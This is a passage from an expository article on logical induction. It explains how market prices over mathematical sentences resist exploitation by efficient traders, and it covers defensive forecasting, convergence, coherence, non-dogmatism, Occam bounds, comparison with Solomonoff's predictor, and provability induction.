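**Budgeter** removes this problem. Given a trader and a budget of b dollars, it alters the trader's orders so that the trader's worth never falls below −b in any remaining world. With a budget of $5, a trader whose worth is −$3 in some world has $2 left there. If its next order would lose $8 in that world, Budgeter cuts the whole order to a quarter of its size, or to less if another world requires it. Once the original orders would have used up the budget, Budgeter cancels all later orders. A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars trades exactly as before.

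Budgeter is also the only subroutine that uses the list of theorems directly. New theorems affect prices by changing which traders can still afford to trade. Adding "1+1=2" to the list rules out the worlds in which its sellers were ahead, and traders that keep selling it run out of money. Traders that buy it can continue, so MarketMaker has to set a high price.

**TradingFirm** combines all the efficient traders, which it lists by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial. No general method exists for checking whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so TradingFirm runs each program only for the number of steps its polynomial allows on day n. It treats a late or meaningless answer as an order to do nothing. The kth trader on the list starts on day k. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for every whole-number budget b, multiplies that copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds up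 the results. The calculation on day n is finite because at most n traders are active and budgets above a certain size no longer affect their orders.

Suppose trader number 20 exploits the prices and, once it has started, is never down by as much as $10. TradingFirm contains a copy of it with a budget of $10, scaled by 2⁻³⁰, or about a billionth. The copy's gains are still unlimited at that scale, and all the other copies together can lose at most $2, because the weighted budgets b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, for trader number k with budget b, add up to 2. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, TradingFirm exploits them too.

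Each day, the full algorithm gives TradingFirm's order to MarketMaker and adopts the prices MarketMaker returns. MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gains below a dollar in every world, so TradingFirm does not exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does. In the discussion under Yuan's article, Oscar Cunningham calls the combined trader a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable but not efficiently computable. The criterion alone would therefore not require protection against it.

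The theorem applies to any deductive process, even one that lists observations, such as the bits of a webcam image, alongside theorems. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) proposes a competing market for beliefs, defends it with a similar aggregate trader, and objects that logical induction depends on a fixed theory. Logical induction tells a reasoner what to believe given PA but does not explain why anyone should trust PA, whereas the competing market is meant to let formal theories earn trust by making money. The objection describes the definition's assumptions fairly, since the deductive process alone determines which worlds remain. But it does not undermine the criterion's answer to logical uncertainty, which is a problem even for people who accept the axioms.

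### Defensive forecasting

The idea of choosing a probability at which an opponent does not want to bet predates logical induction. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, studied a game with three players called Reality, Skeptic and Forecaster. Each round goes as follows.

1. Reality announces some background information.
2. Skeptic announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares he will buy if the forecast is p.
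3. Forecaster announces a probability p.
4. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and Skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p).

Forecaster can prevent Skeptic from gaining in any round. If S(p) = 0 for some p, she announces that value of p. If S is always positive, she announces 1, and if it is always negative, she announces 0. These are the only cases, because a continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign. MarketMaker solves the same problem for many sentences at once.

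This turns a test of forecasts into a method of forecasting. Skeptic uses a strategy that makes him rich if the forecasts violate a particular law of probability. Forecaster prevents him from getting rich, so her forecasts obey that law whatever Reality does. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) compares the method to accounting, because the forecaster corrects past errors and doesn't need to know the future.

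The quality of the forecasts depends on the test, however. Suppose the test requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome in the long run. Vovk and colleagues show that Forecaster can pass by announcing 1 when the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 when they add up to less. The two totals never differ by more than 1, yet the forecasts are useless. A finer test compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each level of probability. An algorithm based on that test gave almost the same forecasts on 1,000 random bits as Laplace's rule, which roughly follows the proportion of 1s so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the algorithm's forecasts fell fairly quickly. The logical induction criterion avoids depending on one weak test by including every continuous betting strategy that an efficient program can produce.

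Forecasting has an analogue of the sentence χ. In 1985, Philip Dawid described a sequence in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong in a predictable direction. Defensive forecasts for this sequence tend to 0.5, and a continuous test cannot sharply separate forecasts just below that value from those just above it. A test with a sharp threshold can separate them, and no deterministic forecaster passes such a test. Forecasters who randomise can do better. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing Skeptic's bets until they are continuous. For yes-or-no outcomes, Forecaster needs to randomise between at most two forecasts.

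Assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences is harder than forecasting in this game for two reasons. First, Reality announces each outcome in the game before the next round, so Skeptic always knows how much money he has. A deductive process may take centuries to settle a sentence, or may never settle it, which is why the 2016 definition values a trader's holdings in many worlds at once. Second, sentences have logical connections that a limited reasoner has not yet noticed. A lemma by Takemura, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, extends defensive forecasting from yes-or-no outcomes to much richer sets of outcomes, but there the forecaster announces a full probability distribution. Such a distribution is coherent from the start, which a logically limited reasoner's probabilities cannot be.

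The older work helps explain how logical inductors differ from Solomonoff induction. Vovk and colleagues contrast two ways of making good forecasts. A forecaster can mix the forecasts of many experts, as Solomonoff induction does, or mix many strategies for betting against the forecaster and then defend against the mixture. The 2016 algorithm takes the second approach. Its traders don't need to predict anything, and a trader that only compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" still improves the market's prices. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe their results as extending work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock (2012), who used prediction markets to build a learning algorithm that bets on events.

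### Larger and smaller classes of traders

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that polynomial time is not essential to the definition. The 2016 paper uses it mainly for convenience, because combinations of polynomial-time calculations usually take polynomial time too. The same construction works for any class of continuous traders that a program can list.

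A smaller class of traders gives a weaker guarantee. If the criterion covered only linear-time traders, the prices could be quicker to calculate, but they would lose some of the properties that follow from the polynomial-time criterion. For example, a pattern that takes quadratic time to spot might remain in the prices forever as a source of profit.

Prices that resist a larger class of traders still meet the original criterion, since that class includes all polynomial-time traders. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* considers traders that may use time polynomial in f(n), where f(n) is the time it takes to calculate whether the nth sentence of some sequence is true. These traders can calculate the answer, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

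The average of two logical inductors therefore need not be a logical inductor. Suppose an ordinary logical inductor prices these sentences near 50 cents, while one built from stronger traders prices them near a dollar if they are true and near zero if they are false. The average price is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. An efficient trader that could not have calculated which sentences are true can now tell from the prices, and can exploit them by buying at 75 cents and selling at 25.

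Replacing polynomial-time traders with exponential-time ones affects how early the prices must reflect a pattern, but not whether they ever do. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a polynomial-time logical inductor's prices resist every exponential-time trader if we keep only those from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2 to the power 2ⁿ for each n). The deductive process must skip the same days. If some exponential-time trader could exploit the remaining prices, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original ones, which is impossible. By day 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the polynomial-time trader would have enough time to work out the other trader's nth order, so it could place the same orders on those days and do nothing on the others.

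The class cannot include every computable trader. A program calculates the market's prices, so a computable trader could run it, learn the day's price of χ in advance, and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share accordingly. This order counts as continuous because it does not vary with the prices. If the trader waits for the deductive process to settle each version of χ before betting on the next, it gains at least 50 cents each time at limited risk. For any computable prices over a theory like PA, some computable trader can therefore exploit them. For the same reason, no logical inductor over PA can calculate its prices in polynomial time.

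## What the beliefs converge to

The logical induction criterion limits trading profits, but it doesn't directly require prices to converge or to obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they do by describing, for each property, an efficient trader that would exploit any market without it. Since no efficient trader exploits a logical inductor, every logical inductor must have the property. The simplest results of this kind are about the limiting beliefs P_∞, the values the prices approach as the days go on.

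### Why prices settle down

A logical inductor's price for any sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). To see why, suppose the price falls below 40 cents infinitely often and also rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader can then repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents. It gains at least 20 cents each time and never has more than 40 cents at stake, so it exploits the prices. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't cross this gap infinitely often, and the same argument applies to any other gap, however narrow. A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that crosses no gap infinitely often must converge. The trader's strategy doesn't depend on whether φ can be proved or disproved, so the result also covers independent sentences.

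The full proof fixes two problems in this sketch. First, it replaces the sharp thresholds with ramps, so that the trader starts buying at 45 cents and has a whole share by 40, then starts selling at 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. Second, it limits how much the trader can hold. A trader that bought a share on every cheap day might buy 10 shares before its first chance to sell, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after that. It would profit on every batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof never owns more than one share, so it can never be down by more than 45 cents, and it still gains at least 10 cents on every share it buys and resells.

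### Why the limit is coherent

By Gaifman's theorem of 1964, the limiting beliefs are coherent if they meet his three conditions. Suppose they violate one of the conditions by more than 10 cents. Because prices converge, the violation is visible in the daily prices from some day onwards. The deductive process also reveals enough theorems, by some day, for the relevant logical fact to follow from them by truth tables. From the later of these two days, a trader can make the same trade every day:

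- If Γ proves φ but φ costs less than 90 cents, the trader buys a share of φ. The share is worth a dollar in every remaining world.
- If Γ refutes φ but φ costs more than 10 cents, the trader sells a share of φ and never owes anything for it.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, their prices should add up to the price of "φ or ψ". Suppose they cost 30 and 40 cents, but "φ or ψ" costs only 58. The trader sells a share of each for 70 cents and buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 58. If one of the two sentences is true, the trader receives a dollar and owes a dollar. If neither is true, it receives and owes nothing. It keeps 12 cents in every remaining world. If "φ or ψ" costs too much, the trader makes the opposite trade.

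In each case the trader gains at least 10 cents a day, so it exploits the market. Its program contains the starting day as a fixed number. Nobody has to know this number, because the criterion covers every efficient trader, including one with the right number.

A logical inductor's beliefs converge to P_∞, a weighted mixture of consistent worlds. For a theory like PA, each world corresponds to a completion, which is a consistent extension of the theory that settles every sentence. In the limit, the inductor is logically omniscient.

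Coherence alone would still allow a reasoner to become certain about every independent sentence, as happens when it simply accepts sentences in turn. The logical induction criterion rules this out.

### Independent sentences keep intermediate probabilities

The statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under this rule, a reasoner should reserve probabilities 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths, because conditioning can never move a belief away from either value. The natural version for logical uncertainty reserves them for sentences that someone has refuted or proved. Logical inductors can break this version on particular days, since the criterion allows any finite number of bad price lists, but their limiting beliefs satisfy it. If Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1, and if Γ does not refute φ, then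 P_∞(φ) > 0, so the limiting belief in an independent sentence is strictly between 0 and 1. Demski's prior is non-dogmatic in the same sense.

To see why, suppose φ is independent and its price tends to 0. A trader starts with a dollar. It buys one share when the price falls to 50 cents, a second at 25 cents, a third at 12.5 cents, and so on, spending half of its remaining money each time. Since the price tends to 0, it eventually passes all of these thresholds.

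| Shares bought | Price of the latest share | Total spent | Worth if φ is false | Worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 25 cents | $0.75 | −$0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | $0.875 | −$0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | about 0.1 cents | $0.999 | −$0.999 | $9.001 |
| 100 | almost nothing | just under $1 | just above −$1 | just over $99 |

The trader never loses more than a dollar. Because Γ does not refute φ, some remaining world always makes φ true, and the trader's worth in such worlds is unbounded, so it exploits the prices. If Γ did refute φ, these worlds would eventually be ruled out and the trader would have lost its money, so the price of a refuted sentence can fall to 0. A similar trader, which sells shares as the price climbs past 50, 75 and 87.5 cents, prevents the price of a sentence that Γ does not prove from tending to 1.

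The proof depends on counting a trader as exploiting the market even if its worth is unlimited in only some of the remaining worlds, because in worlds where φ is false, this trader only loses money. People who find that part of the definition odd have less reason to accept that non-dogmatism follows from resisting Dutch books.

Non-dogmatism also has a price: a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because PA does not prove it.

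### Infinitely many axioms at once

A reasoner can be open-minded about each axiom of a theory with infinitely many axioms while ruling out the theory as a whole. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is such a theory. Let Γ contain only the laws of first-order logic, with no axioms about the membership symbol "∈", which is in the language. Suppose a reasoner gives each axiom of ZFC a probability of 99% and treats the axioms as independent. The probability that the first thousand are all true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This probability tends to 0 as more axioms are included, so she would be certain that at least one axiom is false.

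Logical inductors avoid this because of a stronger property called uniform non-dogmatism. For any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, ... that a program can print and that are together consistent with Γ, there is some ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. For example, let φ_n be the claim that the first n axioms of ZFC are all true. If ZFC is consistent, the probability of φ_n never falls below ε, so the infinitely many axioms together have a probability of at least ε.

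The proof uses a family of traders, numbered k = 1, 2, 3, .... Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of sentences on the list, but only at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it never spends more than a dollar. If no ε works, every trader eventually finds a sentence cheap enough to complete its purchases. Trader k is then worth at least k dollars in any world where the whole list is true, and such a world always remains possible because the list is consistent.

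A combination of traders from the family can have unlimited winnings even if no single member does. For example, one can take traders 4, 16, 64 and so on, and scale their orders by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Together they risk at most a dollar, while their possible winnings are at least 2, 4, 8 dollars and so on. The combined trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion.

### Simpler sentences have higher minimum probabilities

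Non-dogmatism doesn't determine how close the belief in an independent sentence can get to 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound that depends on how simple the sentence is.

Prefix complexity measures how simple a sentence is. Its definition uses a universal Turing machine, a computer that can imitate any other, which here reads its input one bit at a time. The prefix complexity of a sentence φ, written κ(φ), is the number of bits in the shortest input that makes this machine print φ. A sentence that contains a million patternless digits has a high complexity, while one that contains a million 7s has a low complexity because a short program can print it. If coin tosses supply the input, the machine prints φ with a probability of at least 2^(−κ(φ)). The machine prints only one sentence on each run, so the values of 2^(−κ(φ)) for all sentences add up to at most 1.

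The Occam bounds, named after Occam's razor, are as follows. For every logical inductor there is a constant C above 0 such that

- P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) for every sentence φ that Γ does not refute;
- P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) for every sentence φ that Γ does not prove.

For a sentence with a complexity of 20 bits, the lower bound is C divided by 1,048,576, and each further bit halves it. Choosing a different universal machine changes only the constant C. The theorem gives no value for C, so it doesn't set a numerical minimum probability for any particular sentence. It also allows a complicated sentence to be very probable.

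The proof resembles the previous one. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence φ, at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ, so it spends at most a dollar in total. If no constant C works, every trader in the family can complete its purchase of some unrefuted sentence, and a combination of the traders exploits the market. No program can compute κ(φ) for every φ, so each trader uses the shortest suitable input it has found so far. Its estimate of 2^(−κ(φ)) can therefore only rise towards the true value.

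### Comparison with Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of how to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far also favours simplicity. The universal semimeasure M assigns each finite string σ the probability that a universal machine's output begins with σ when coin tosses supply its input. M is called a semimeasure because the probabilities of "σ followed by 0" and "σ followed by 1" can add up to less than the probability of σ. This happens because some programs print a few bits and then nothing more.

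M gives every computable sequence a positive probability, and simpler sequences get more. It predicts as well as any computable method, apart from a fixed amount of extra error. M is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it from below. The program runs more and more inputs for longer and adds up the probabilities of those that have printed σ so far, so its estimate of M(σ) never falls.

To compare M with a logical inductor, we add new sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them. We can read b_n as "the nth observation is a 1". The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅", and P_∞(01101) is the limiting belief in that sentence. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that P_∞ dominates M, meaning that for some constant C above 0,

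P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every finite string σ.

This inequality bounds how badly the limiting beliefs can predict. Suppose the observations follow a computable rule, M gives the infinite sequence a probability of 1/100, and C is 1/10. Then P_∞ gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 1/1,000. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each bit given the bits before it. At most nine of these factors can be one half or less, since ten would bring the product below 1/1,000. The factors must also tend to 1, so the predictions eventually become almost certain and correct.

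The traders behind this theorem buy strings priced far below their probability under M. Trader k buys σ only when σ's price is below M(σ)/(2(k + 1)). Each dollar it spends therefore buys an average payout of more than 2(k + 1) dollars, where the average is over sequences weighted by M, so once it has spent 50 cents, its average payout exceeds k + 1 dollars. Some sequence must pay at least the average, and a world with that sequence always remains possible because no axiom mentions the new sentences.

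### Why Solomonoff's predictor cannot handle arithmetic

P_∞'s domination of the universal semimeasure M is strict, meaning that for every constant C, some string σ has P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ). The difference shows up in strings that describe completions of arithmetic. If we list all sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order, we can write a completion of PA as an infinite string whose nth bit is 1 if the nth sentence is true in that completion. By uniform non-dogmatism, a logical inductor that starts with no axioms of arithmetic gives the set of all these completions a positive probability, while M gives it probability 0.

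Garrabrant and colleagues prove this using a known result from computability theory. Their argument can be adapted to completions of PA as follows.

1. Suppose M gives the completions of PA a total probability of 10%. For some length k, the strings of length k with which completions begin have a total probability of at most 12%. There are finitely many such strings, so we can write them into a program.
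2. We ask this program whether some other program outputs 1. It approximates M from below until it has found a probability of 8% on strings that start in one of the listed ways and are long enough to contain an answer. It then gives the answer with the larger share, which is at least 4%.
3. Suppose PA settles the question and the program's answer is wrong. No completion contains the wrong answer, so all the completions must fit into the remaining 12% − 4% = 8%. But they have 10%, so the answer can't be wrong.
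4. PA can prove what a program outputs whenever it does output something. Our program therefore answers correctly about every program that outputs 0 or 1, and it gives some answer about all the others.
5. We can now write a program that asks for the answer about itself and does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The answer about this program is wrong, which contradicts step 4.

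Step 2 works because approximations to M never fall, so no probability the program has found is lost later. A logical inductor's prices can rise and fall as they converge to P_∞, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

The result also explains why, according to Garrabrant and his co-authors, Solomonoff's predictor M can't simply be reused for logical uncertainty. If the bits stood for sentences of arithmetic and M were conditioned on another axiom of PA each day, the probability of the accumulated axioms would tend to 0 under M. Conditional probabilities can behave badly when the denominator approaches 0.

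### Conditioning on a sentence or a theory

The probability of φ given ψ is normally the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. With a logical inductor's daily prices, this ratio can exceed 1. For example, if the prices on day 17 don't yet reflect that "φ and ψ" implies ψ, then "φ and ψ" might cost 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, which gives a ratio of 12. The definition therefore caps conditional probabilities at 1. It also sets them to 1 when the price of ψ is 0, which we can justify by the principle that everything follows from a contradiction.

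Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices P_n(φ given ψ) form a logical inductor over the theory Γ with ψ added as an axiom. This property is called closure under conditioning. The conditional prices therefore have all the general properties of logical inductors, including convergence and coherence.

The idea of the proof is that a trader in the original market can imitate any bet at the conditional prices. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 50 cents, so that the conditional price of φ is 60 cents. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells 0.6 shares of ψ, also for 30 cents. There are three possible outcomes:

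- If ψ is false, the trader receives nothing and owes nothing.
- If ψ and φ are both true, it receives a dollar and owes 60 cents, so it gains 40 cents.
- If ψ is true and φ is false, it receives nothing and owes 60 cents.

This is the same as buying φ for 60 cents, except that the bet has no effect if ψ is false. A trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore be turned into one that exploits the original prices. The cap causes little trouble, because buying φ at a conditional price of a dollar can't make a profit, so the new trader can skip those purchases.

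The theorem also covers conditioning on a growing list of sentences, with the first n sentences used on day n. The imitator needs the price of the conjunction of these sentences to stay above some fixed positive level, and uniform non-dogmatism guarantees such a level in the limit if the sentences are consistent with Γ. In their 2017 abridgement, Garrabrant and colleagues describe non-dogmatism as an inductive property because it lets a reasoner condition its beliefs on new claims without trouble.

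Logical inductors are closed under conditioning, so we can get one for PA by starting with a logical inductor that has no axioms and conditioning its prices on the first n axioms of PA on day n. Conditioning the same starting prices on the axioms of ZFC gives a logical inductor for set theory. This partly answers the complaint that logical induction takes a fixed theory for granted, since a reasoner can put off choosing her axioms. But closure under conditioning gives her no reason to choose PA over another consistent theory. Even conditioning on inconsistent axioms trivially gives a logical inductor, because no worlds remain in which a trader could have any worth.

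### Empirical learning and the unreachable limit

Together, these results make logical induction a theory of learning from observation as well as from proof. A reasoner can condition on reports of what she has seen in the same way as on axioms. Because her limiting beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure, they are at least as good as Solomonoff's about further observations, up to a constant factor. She also keeps learning mathematics after accepting the reports, because logical induction is closed under conditioning. This is useful in science, where people are often unsure both which hypothesis is true and what each one implies.

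However, the empirical guarantee is about P_∞, and a reasoner never has P_∞. On day n she has P_n, which may still be far from the limit for any string of observations she cares about. She can't calculate how long to wait, either. Garrabrant and colleagues show this for any theory that can describe computations, such as PA. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, such as 1%, and name a day after which the sentence's price will stay above 99% if it is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

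1. Look for a proof of φ. If one turns up, φ is a theorem.
2. For smaller and smaller margins, look for a day after the named one on which the price of φ is too low. If one turns up, φ is not a theorem.

One of the searches must succeed. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so for a small enough margin, the price eventually stays more than that margin below 1. The searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of PA. No program can do that, so no program can compute the days. A sentence whose price has stayed at 99.9% for a million days may be a theorem whose proof has not yet been found, or an independent sentence whose price will never converge to 1.

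## Recognising patterns before the proofs arrive

Coherence in the limit doesn't constrain a reasoner's prices on any particular day, so it gives her little help when she has to answer a question on day n. For Garrabrant and colleagues, the main appeal of logical inductors is that their prices come to reflect many patterns long before the deductive process confirms them.

### A slow program with three possible outputs

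Suppose a program prg takes a number n and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but slows down so much as n grows that nobody can run it on large inputs. Suppose also that PA doesn't prove the general claim "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2". One such program spends its first n steps looking for a proof of a contradiction in PA, outputs 3 if it finds one, and otherwise does a long calculation that ends in 0, 1 or 2. If PA proved that this program never outputs 3, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

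PA does prove each instance of the claim, because the steps of running prg on a particular input amount to a proof. These proofs get progressively longer. Suppose the deductive process reaches the instance for input n on day 10ⁿ. Writing down the instance is much easier than proving it, since one only has to insert n into a fixed formula. The instances therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems.

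The property called provability induction covers all such sequences. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, ... is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences. As n grows, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 if every sentence is a theorem and to 0 if the theory refutes every sentence, however long the proofs are. A reasoner who has picked up the pattern by day 100 is almost certain on that day that prg(100) is 0, 1 or 2, although the deductive process won't confirm it until day 10¹⁰⁰.

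### A trader that waits for each proof

The proof of provability induction again describes a trader that would profit if the property failed. Suppose the price of the nth instance on day n is 90 cents or less on infinitely many days. Each share will eventually be worth a dollar, so a trader might buy one on every such day. But if the price is 90 cents every day, this trader will have paid $900 by day 1,000, when the deductive process has confirmed only the instances for inputs 1, 2 and 3. The process has not yet ruled out a world where the other 997 instances are false, and in that world the trader is down $897. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market, even though every share it buys is underpriced.

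The trader in the proof buys one share of a sentence, then waits until that sentence is true in every remaining world before buying another. With the same price and delays as before, it makes the following purchases.

| Purchase | Day of purchase | Day the proof arrives | Lowest worth while waiting | Worth after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −$0.90 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | −$0.80 | $0.20 |
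| 3 | 10¹⁰ | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ | −$0.70 | $0.30 |

This trader makes money very slowly, but the definition of exploitation sets no time limit. The trader never risks more than 90 cents, and its winnings have no upper limit. A logical inductor's prices therefore can't be 10 cents too low on infinitely many days, and the same argument works for any other margin. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose this trader to make the proof easy, and that a cleverer one could exploit such prices faster.

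To be legitimate, the trader replaces the sharp threshold with a ramp, as in earlier proofs, and holds at most one share's worth of unconfirmed sentences in total. It must also use no more than polynomial time to check whether a sentence has been confirmed, even though the deductive process may be slow to compute. On day n, the trader therefore runs each check for at most n steps and treats the sentence as unconfirmed if the check hasn't finished. It eventually detects each proof, though possibly late.

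The trader's program contains a rule for writing down the instances but no proof that they are all true. The trader makes money because the instances are theorems, so it doesn't need such a proof, and for prg none exists in PA.

### How far ahead of the proofs

In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the gap between believing a theorem and proving it can grow faster than any computable function. Let f be any computable function, such as one that sends n to a tower of powers of n. For each n, Gödel's methods give a sentence G(n) that the theory proves equivalent to "G(n) has no proof of f(n) characters or fewer".

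1. Suppose G(n) had a proof that short. The theory could verify the proof and so refute G(n), which would make the theory inconsistent. Hence there is no such proof.
2. Only finitely many strings have f(n) characters or fewer. The theory can go through them all and confirm that none is a proof of G(n), so it proves G(n).
3. By step 1, every proof of G(n) has more than f(n) characters.

Writing down G(n) takes roughly as many steps as n has digits. By provability induction, the price of G(n) on day n tends to a dollar as n grows. If the deductive process outputs the theorems with proofs of at most n characters on day n, it doesn't output G(n) until after day f(n).

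Garrabrant and colleagues compare recognising patterns before the proofs arrive to the relationship between G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan found formulas without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. In the analogy, Ramanujan is an efficient program that generates theorems by some heuristic, Hardy's slow checking is the deductive process, and Hardy's beliefs are the market's prices. Once Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he starts to believe new ones as soon as he hears them, even if their proofs are far beyond his ability to check.

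A logical inductor does more than the analogy suggests. Hardy knew which formulas came from Ramanujan, but a logical inductor is not told which sentences belong together, and provability induction holds for every efficient generator of theorems at the same time. However, it requires a generator more reliable than a human mathematician, one that makes only finitely many mistakes. It does not cover a Ramanujan who keeps getting one claim in twenty wrong forever.

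### What the reasoner learns about the program

Provability induction settles some questions about prg and leaves others open.

| Claim | Price on day n as n grows |
|---|---|
| "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" | Tends to 1 |
| "prg(n) is 3" | Tends to 0 |
| "prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2 for every x up to 10ⁿ" | Tends to 1 |
| "prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2 for every x" | Tends to a value below 1 |
| "prg(n) is 2" | Provability induction does not apply |

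For each n, the claim about every x up to 10ⁿ is a theorem, since running prg on all those inputs would prove it. The reasoner therefore comes to trust prg over ranges that grow much faster than her experience of it. But she never becomes certain of the claim about every x, because PA doesn't prove it and non-dogmatism therefore keeps its limiting price below a dollar. This failure of Gaifman inductivity matters little to someone who wants to know what prg will do on a particular large input.

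The claim "prg(n) is 2" is true for some inputs and false for others, so the claims for successive n form neither a sequence of theorems nor a sequence of refuted sentences. The reasoner can learn that prg has only three possible outputs without learning which one it will give for a particular n.

### Why the nth sentence on the nth day

Many properties of logical inductors have the same form as provability induction, and Garrabrant and his co-authors describe this form with the phrase "in a timely manner". Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and p₁, p₂, ... an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities. A market assigns these probabilities to these sentences in a timely manner if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a number N such that P_n(φ_n) is within ε of p_n for every n above N. The definition puts no limit on the size of N, so "timely" learning can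 still be slow.

In the spreadsheet picture, where rows are sentences and columns are days, the definition concerns a diagonal, which holds the probability of the first sentence on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. For example, the nth sentence might say that the sum of 2n ones is even, giving "1+1 is even", "1+1+1+1 is even", and so on. A reasoner who has noticed the pattern gives the nth sentence a probability near 100% by day n.

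Provability induction also covers sentences off this diagonal, because any efficiently computable way of picking sentences out of the sequence gives another sequence to which the theorem applies. The even-numbered sentences φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, ... are also theorems that a program can write down efficiently, and so are the odd-numbered ones. The theorem applies to both, so the reasoner comes to believe at least two new sentences a day. It also applies to the sentences numbered 10n³ + 3 and to those numbered n², where one looks at the 10,000th sentence on day 100.

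For sentences as short as the ones about prg, one can look even further ahead. The number 10ⁿ has only n + 1 digits, so the sequence of sentences "prg(10ⁿ) is 0, 1 or 2" can still be computed efficiently. Such exponential jumps are not always possible, because in other sequences the sentence numbered 10ⁿ may take exponentially long to write.

### Prices that stay right

Provability induction alone doesn't stop the reasoner from learning something and then forgetting it. The price of "prg(1000) is 0, 1 or 2" could be 99 cents on day 1,000, then fall to 20 cents for a while much later, still long before the proof arrives. Another property, persistence of knowledge, prevents this from happening infinitely often. If the gap between the limiting beliefs P_∞(φ_n) and some efficiently computable probabilities p_n tends to 0 as n grows, then so does the largest gap between P_m(φ_n) and p_n over all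 days m ≥ n.

Each instance of the claim about prg has a limiting price of 1, so every p_n is 1. For any margin, such as 1%, all but finitely many instances therefore have prices above 99% from day n onwards, where n is the instance's number. Persistence also has one-sided versions. If the limiting beliefs are eventually at least p_n, then the prices from day n onwards are also at least p_n, apart from an error that tends to 0. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

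These results need an efficiently computable sequence of target probabilities. Preemptive learning does not. It says, roughly, that if the market is going to follow a pattern eventually, it follows it in a timely manner. Its statement uses the long-run floor of a sequence, written lim inf, which is the highest number that the sequence eventually stays above, give or take any margin. The long-run ceiling, lim sup, is the corresponding number from above. For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

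lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n from day n onwards),

lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup (lowest price of φ_n from day n onwards).

Suppose every sentence φ_n, "prg(n) is 2", is priced at 30 cents at some point on or after day n, before prg's output becomes known and the price goes to 0 or 1. The highest price of each sentence from day n onwards is then at least 30 cents, so by the equation for floors, P_n(φ_n) can be below 30 cents by any fixed margin only finitely many times. The lowest price is at most 30 cents, so by the equation for ceilings, the same holds for prices above 30 cents. The price on day n must therefore tend to 30 cents. Whether the market will settle on 30 cents for such sentences, and whether that is a sensible price, depends on how it handles statistical patterns.

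The trader behind preemptive learning buys a share in a sentence at 20 cents and sells it when the price reaches 30. It gains 10 cents whether or not the sentence is true, because it sells the share before the answer arrives. If a sequence repeats one sentence forever, the equation for floors implies that the price's long-run floor equals its long-run ceiling, so the price converges.

### Keeping track of unfinished investments

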